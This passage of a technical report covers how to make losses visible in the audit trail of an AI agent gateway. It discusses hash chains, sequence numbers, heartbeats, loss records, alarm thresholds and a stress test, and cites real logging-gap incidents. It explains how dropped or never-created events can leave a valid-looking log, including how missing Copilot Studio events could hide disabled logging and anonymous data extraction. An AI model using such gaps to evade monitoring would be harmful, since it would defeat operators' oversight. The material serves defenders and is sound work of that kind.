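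The gateway cannot always record the outcome of a request it sends to an outside service. If it sends a payment request and the connection fails before the reply arrives, the service may or may not have made the payment. A durable log guarantees that investigators can see the attempt, but they may need the payment service's records to learn the result.

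## How to make every loss visible

A gateway with reserved storage can protect the records of revocations and approvals, but a long enough flood will still make it lose routine events. Investigators can work with an incomplete audit trail if they know what is missing. Otherwise, they may mistake a gap for a quiet period.

### Why a valid hash chain can be incomplete

In a hash chain, each event contains a hash of the one before it, so changing or removing an event in the middle breaks the next link. But the chain can't reveal events lost before they reach the program that builds it. If a queue drops one, the program links the next event to the last one it received, and every hash is still correct.

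Microsoft's audit specification allows events to be lost without breaking the hash chain. The toolkit's central collector assigns an identifier to each entry on arrival and links it to the previous entry. The verification function recomputes the hashes and checks the links. If the toolkit's drop-oldest queue feeds the collector and discards 300,000 events before they arrive, the function still reports a valid chain.

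The specification lists "sequential entry IDs" as a way to detect gaps, but it also requires those IDs to be random, so nobody can tell from two IDs whether there was an entry between them. The toolkit's turn counters go up by one each time, but they cover only file changes within a session.

A source can make gaps visible by numbering events before they enter the queue. Suppose the queue drops the third and fourth of these five events:

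| Event | Numbered before the queue | Numbered after the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads a transaction | 1 | 1 |
| Agent asks to delete it | 2 | 2 |
| Operator approves the deletion | 3 (dropped) | None (dropped) |
| Gateway deletes the transaction | 4 (dropped) | None (dropped) |
| Agent reads the account balance | 5 | 3 |

If a queue drops the third and fourth of five events, the loss is visible only if the events were numbered before they entered the queue. When the gateway numbers them first, the sink holds events 1, 2 and 5, which shows that two are missing. When the sink numbers events on arrival, it holds 1, 2 and 3, and the agent appears to have asked for a deletion that nobody approved. A hash chain built after the queue is valid in both cases, so the verification program has to check the numbers as well as the hashes.

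A hash chain built before events enter the queue would also reveal this gap, because the fifth event would contain the hash of an event the sink doesn't have. Sharif's format works this way if the recorder links records before sending them. However, its record identifiers are random, so a broken link shows that records are missing but not how many.

The hash also has to cover the sequence number, or an intruder could renumber the remaining events without breaking the chain. Microsoft's hash covers nine fields, none of them a sequence number, but a developer could put the number in one of them, the `data` field.

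ACGP includes a sequence number in each entry's hash. It claims that any auditor with the chain can verify that nobody removed or modified an entry, but this doesn't hold for entries removed from the end. If someone deletes the last ten, the rest still form a valid chain with consecutive numbers. The auditor needs a later number or hash from a source outside the chain to notice the deletion. ACGP makes publishing hashes to an outside service optional, and it doesn't specify whether the software numbers entries before or after the point where it might lose them.

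### Which losses each check detects

Sequence numbers miss some losses that other checks detect:

| Check | Loss in the middle | Loss of the last events | Failure of the source | Event never created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Drop counter | If the source counted it | If the source counted it | No | No |
| Heartbeat with latest number | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
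| Closing record count | Yes | If the closing record arrives | Only as an unclosed session | No |
| Tool server's own log | For calls that ran | For calls that ran | For calls that ran | For calls that ran |

#### Sequence numbers

Each source needs its own counter, because several copies of a gateway would otherwise have to coordinate every number. Separate counters for mandatory transitions and routine events show which class a missing event belonged to. If a source keeps its counter in memory, the numbers start again at 1 after a restart, so each event also needs a run identifier.

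The sink has to allow for late and duplicate events. It should wait longer than the slowest retry before it treats a missing sequence number as a loss. It should also count distinct sequence numbers instead of records, because a duplicate can hide a loss. A sink that receives events 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5 has the expected five records, but event 3 is missing. According to Splunk, which makes log-analysis software, Microsoft's feed of Microsoft 365 activity delivers data at least once, so the same data can arrive twice.

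#### Drop counters

A drop counter gives the number of events a source discarded, but not which ones. The counter can vanish in a crash, and it misses events that disappear later, for example on a failed disk. It is more useful as part of a balance for each source:

created = stored + dropped + waiting

Suppose a gateway created 10,000 events. The sink stored 9,200 of them, the gateway counted 500 as dropped, and 200 are still in the queue. The other 100 are unaccounted for. Microsoft's specification requires metrics for entries written, entries dropped and queue depth, but not for entries created, so an operator would have to add that count.

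#### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a small record that a source sends at fixed intervals, even when it has no events to report. If a source sends one every 30 seconds and the sink raises an alarm after three are missing, operators learn of a failure in about 90 seconds.

Heartbeats need to take the same route as the events. *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026), from the security company WatchGuard, reports that a background task delivering Microsoft 365 telemetry had stopped running correctly. The company took 56.5 hours to restore it. Heartbeats could have revealed the fault within minutes, but only if they were sent through that task, since heartbeats on another route would have continued as normal.

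A simple heartbeat can arrive even when other events are lost. If it includes the latest sequence number, the sink can detect partial losses and events missing from the end of the stream. After a crash, it may be unclear which events were created since the last heartbeat. If that heartbeat was sent 30 seconds before the crash, an agent making 240 calls a minute could have made up to 120 calls since then.

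#### Closing record counts

Sharif's draft recommends that every session end with a closing record, which must contain a hash covering the session and should give the number of records. If the count is six and the sink has five records, one is missing.

The closing record comes last, so a crash can easily prevent it from being written. The draft calls a session without one "orphaned" and recommends that the monitoring system create a substitute. But the monitoring system can calculate the count and hash only from the records it received, so if the last three never arrived, the substitute will still match the incomplete session. The monitoring system should therefore mark the substitute's count as a minimum. If every record of a session is lost, the monitoring system has no orphaned session to find, so the source also needs to number its sessions.

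#### The tool server's own log

Operators need evidence from outside the gateway to detect events that it never created. The tool server, which carries out the call, often keeps its own log. If a payment service lists 51 payments and the audit trail lists 50, either the gateway failed to record one or someone made a payment without going through the gateway. Matching the logs is much easier if the gateway creates an identifier for each call and sends it to the tool server.

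Refused calls, approvals and revocations don't reach the tool server. To find lost permission records, an operator can start from a known state, apply every recorded grant and revocation, and compare the result with the permissions now in force. This check would miss a permission that someone granted and then revoked if both records were lost.

Sharif also recommends keeping a searchable copy and an append-only copy of the trail and comparing them hourly or daily. The comparison can reveal damage to either copy, but it doesn't replace the tool server's log. Both copies come from the same recorder, so any event lost before they were made is missing from both.

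### What a loss record contains

When a source drops events, it should write a loss record that shows investigators what is missing and why. The following example uses made-up values for a ten-second flood of 5,000 events a second, in which the queue repeatedly drops 400 events and keeps 100:

```json
{
  "id": "aud_90112",
  "created_at": "2026-10-07T09:20:10Z",
  "action": "audit.events_lost",
  "source": "gateway_02",
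  "source_run": "run_31",
  "class": "routine",
  "first_missing": 88411,
  "last_missing": 138310,
  "count": 40000,
  "count_exact": true,
  "first_at": "2026-10-07T09:20:00.000Z",
  "last_at": "2026-10-07T09:20:09.980Z",
  "cause": "queue_full",
  "drop_policy": "drop_oldest"
}
```

The range from the first to the last missing number contains 49,900 events. The source dropped 40,000 of them, so the sink should hold the other 9,900. If it holds only 9,700, another 200 disappeared without being declared. The drop policy helps investigators judge which part of the flood probably survived.

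The sink can create a loss record when it detects a gap, but it usually can't determine the cause. The source can record why it dropped events, but a crash can destroy its count. The source should therefore write a short record at the first drop and complete it when the drops stop. If the source crashes in between, the short record still shows when the loss began. Its count should then be "unknown", because a zero would suggest that nothing was lost.

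#### Why loss records need their own space and route

If a source puts a loss record in the overflowing queue, it can lose that record too. It also can't save the record to a full disk.

The source can set aside a small block of disk space for each class of event and keep one loss record in it. If more losses occur before the sink confirms the record, the source extends that record's range and adds to its count. This loses some detail about when each burst occurred, but the record never outgrows its space. With 100 sources, five classes and 1 KB per record, the reserved space totals 500 KB.

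The record also needs its own worker and connection. It could go directly to the system that alerts operators, with a separate rate limit from the collector's. If the whole network fails, the record has to wait on disk, and the receiving system's only warning is that heartbeats stop arriving.

### What operators should measure

Operators need to see a loss coming, or at least hear about it soon afterwards. The alarm levels below are starting points, and each operator should adjust them to the system:

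| Measure | What it can reveal | Example alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| Queue occupancy | The queue is about to overflow | 50 percent full |
| Age of the oldest unsent event | The sink or worker has stalled | One minute |
| Drops by class | Which kind of evidence is missing | Any mandatory event |
| Days of storage left | The disk will fill before someone can act | Seven days |
| Delay until an alert | Alarms arrive too late to be useful | Five minutes |

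A small queue can fill in a fraction of a second, so occupancy readings taken every minute may show it empty before and after an overflow. To catch these short floods, the program should report the highest occupancy since the previous reading.

The age of the oldest event distinguishes a brief burst from a stalled sink and shows how close the source is to any time limit on stored events. Microsoft states that Monitoring Agent, one of its log-collection programs, keeps unsent data for at most 8.5 hours. If the connection fails at 18:00 and nobody notices until 09:00, at least 6.5 hours of data will be lost.

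An estimate of how long storage will last should use recent growth as well as the long-term average. A disk with 200 GB free lasts 100 days at 2 GB a day, but only about 25 hours in a flood that writes 2.2 MB a second.

Operators can measure alert delay by deliberately causing a harmless loss and timing how long the warning takes to reach a person. Sharif's draft requires an alert within an hour of a chain break in a high-risk system. It isn't clear whether the hour starts when the chain breaks or when someone detects the break. If it starts on detection, a system that checks its records once a day could comply even if it sent the alert 25 hours after the break.

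#### How much warning an 80 percent threshold gives

If a buffer holds *C* bytes and raises an alarm when a fraction *h* is full, the time left is

(1 − *h*) × *C* / (*f* − *d*)

where *f* is the number of bytes written per second and *d* is the number removed. In ACGP's 512 MB write-ahead log, the alarm at 80 percent leaves 102.4 MB. If the main store is down, nothing leaves the log, and 440-byte events fill the remaining space in the following times:

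| Events a second | Bytes a second | Time from alarm to full |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 KB | 6.5 hours |
| 100 | 44 KB | 39 minutes |
| 1,000 | 440 KB | 3.9 minutes |
| 5,000 | 2.2 MB | 47 seconds |

The alarm gives an operator time to respond at ordinary load, but at 5,000 events a second, a monitor that checks once a minute might not detect the problem until the log is full. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because even an empty log would fill in under four minutes. An hour's warning would require 7.9 GB of free space when the alarm goes off, which means a log of almost 40 GB if the threshold stays at 80 percent. Without that space, the gateway has to limit calls automatically because an operator can't respond in time.

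### Logging gaps that people found late

A gap in the logs can last a long time before anyone outside the responsible company knows about it. In September 2024, Microsoft lost security logs because of a bug in the programs that uploaded them. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, the loss began late on 2 September and Microsoft detected it on 5 September. The company took another two weeks to introduce a partial workaround and could not recover some of the data.

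The missing data included records of sign-ins and alerts from Microsoft's security monitoring product. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had informed all affected customers, but the notice was created on 3 October, a month after the loss began, according to cloudscout.one's listing, *MC903318* (2024). Only some of the upload programs malfunctioned, so simple heartbeats might not have revealed the problem. Customers might have noticed it by comparing Microsoft's sign-in records with those of their own applications.

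Audit logs can also miss events for reasons unrelated to volume. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test of Microsoft's product for building AI agents. The researchers created an agent, changed its authentication and logging settings, shared it and published it. After 24 hours, they searched the audit log. It was missing four types of event that Microsoft's documentation listed, including the changes to authentication and logging.

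Someone with permission to edit an agent could therefore have removed its login requirement, turned off its conversation logging and extracted its data anonymously. The log would have contained no record of these changes. The researchers noticed the problem by chance while studying a phishing technique. They confirmed that it existed from 29 August 2025 but couldn't establish when it began. Sequence numbers, drop counters and heartbeats would all have looked normal if the software never created the events.

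*Incident 1218* in the AI Incident Database describes a similar gap, in which Microsoft 365 Copilot reportedly let users summarize files without leaving an audit entry. Microsoft reportedly fixed the gap on 17 August 2025 and chose not to notify customers.

### An acceptance test for the whole path

An operator can look for such gaps before an incident by repeating what Datadog's researchers did under much harsher conditions. The test needs an isolated copy of the gateway with the production settings, its own disk and sink, and dummy tools that can't affect real data. A separate program triggers known events and records each one outside the gateway, along with the sequence number the gateway returns.

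1. **Insert known events.** At ordinary load, the program grants and revokes permissions, approves drafts, changes a policy and changes the logging settings. Every event must reach the sink.
2. **Raise the load.** The program sends more and more routine calls until events arrive several times faster than the sink can store them. It continues to insert mandatory transitions at random moments.
3. **Stop the sink.** The outage has to outlast all timeouts and retries. In Microsoft's toolkit, it should also cover at least two of the circuit breaker's 60-second pauses.
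4. **Fill the storage.** With the sink still stopped, the program fills the ordinary log and then attempts a grant and a revocation. The gateway should record both while its reserve has room, and after that refuse only the grant.
5. **Restart.** The tester kills the gateway without warning and starts it again while the disk is still full.
6. **Compare.** The tester restores the sink, waits for the backlog to clear and compares the sink's contents with the list.

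The gateway passes only if every event on the list is in the sink or covered by a loss record, and the counts in the loss records match the number of missing events. A gateway could meet this condition by declaring everything lost, so the operator must also require that no mandatory transitions are missing as long as they stay within the reserve's stated limits.

Restarting the gateway on a full disk can reveal problems that don't appear while it is running. During an outage at Inngest, a company that runs background jobs for software developers, the disks of its event-streaming system filled up (Inngest, 2025). The system ran in containers that couldn't start with full disks, and staff couldn't reach the disks without a running container. The gateway therefore needs free space to start up as well as space for its records.

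Production settings matter because a safeguard may exist but be switched off. On 14 November 2024, Cloudflare (2024), a company that carries web traffic for other businesses, lost about 55 percent of the logs it normally sends to customers over roughly 3.5 hours. An error emptied the list of customers whose logs its software should forward, so the software forwarded everyone's to avoid losing any. The next system tried to maintain about 40 times its usual number of buffers and stopped responding.

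Cloudflare reversed the original change in under five minutes, but recovery took hours. The overloaded system had protection against this problem, but nobody had configured it. Cloudflare normally sends about 4.5 trillion log entries a day, so it lost roughly 360 billion, assuming even traffic. The company acknowledged that it had not regularly tested whether its systems could handle this fallback, and it planned regular "overload tests".

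A test with more events can detect rarer losses. If the gateway randomly loses one in 1,000 mandatory events, a test with 100 of them has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing the loss, while a test with 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. Real losses often come in blocks or occur only if a restart falls within a few milliseconds during a write, so the tester should also repeat the restart many times at random moments.

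An operator should repeat the full test after each significant update, because later changes can undo a fix. Microsoft fixed the logging of all four event types that Datadog Security Labs had reported missing, but two failed again in tests the following month. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the fault. Between updates, a scheduled program can change a dummy agent's permissions in production every day and raise an alarm if the resulting event doesn't reach the sink.
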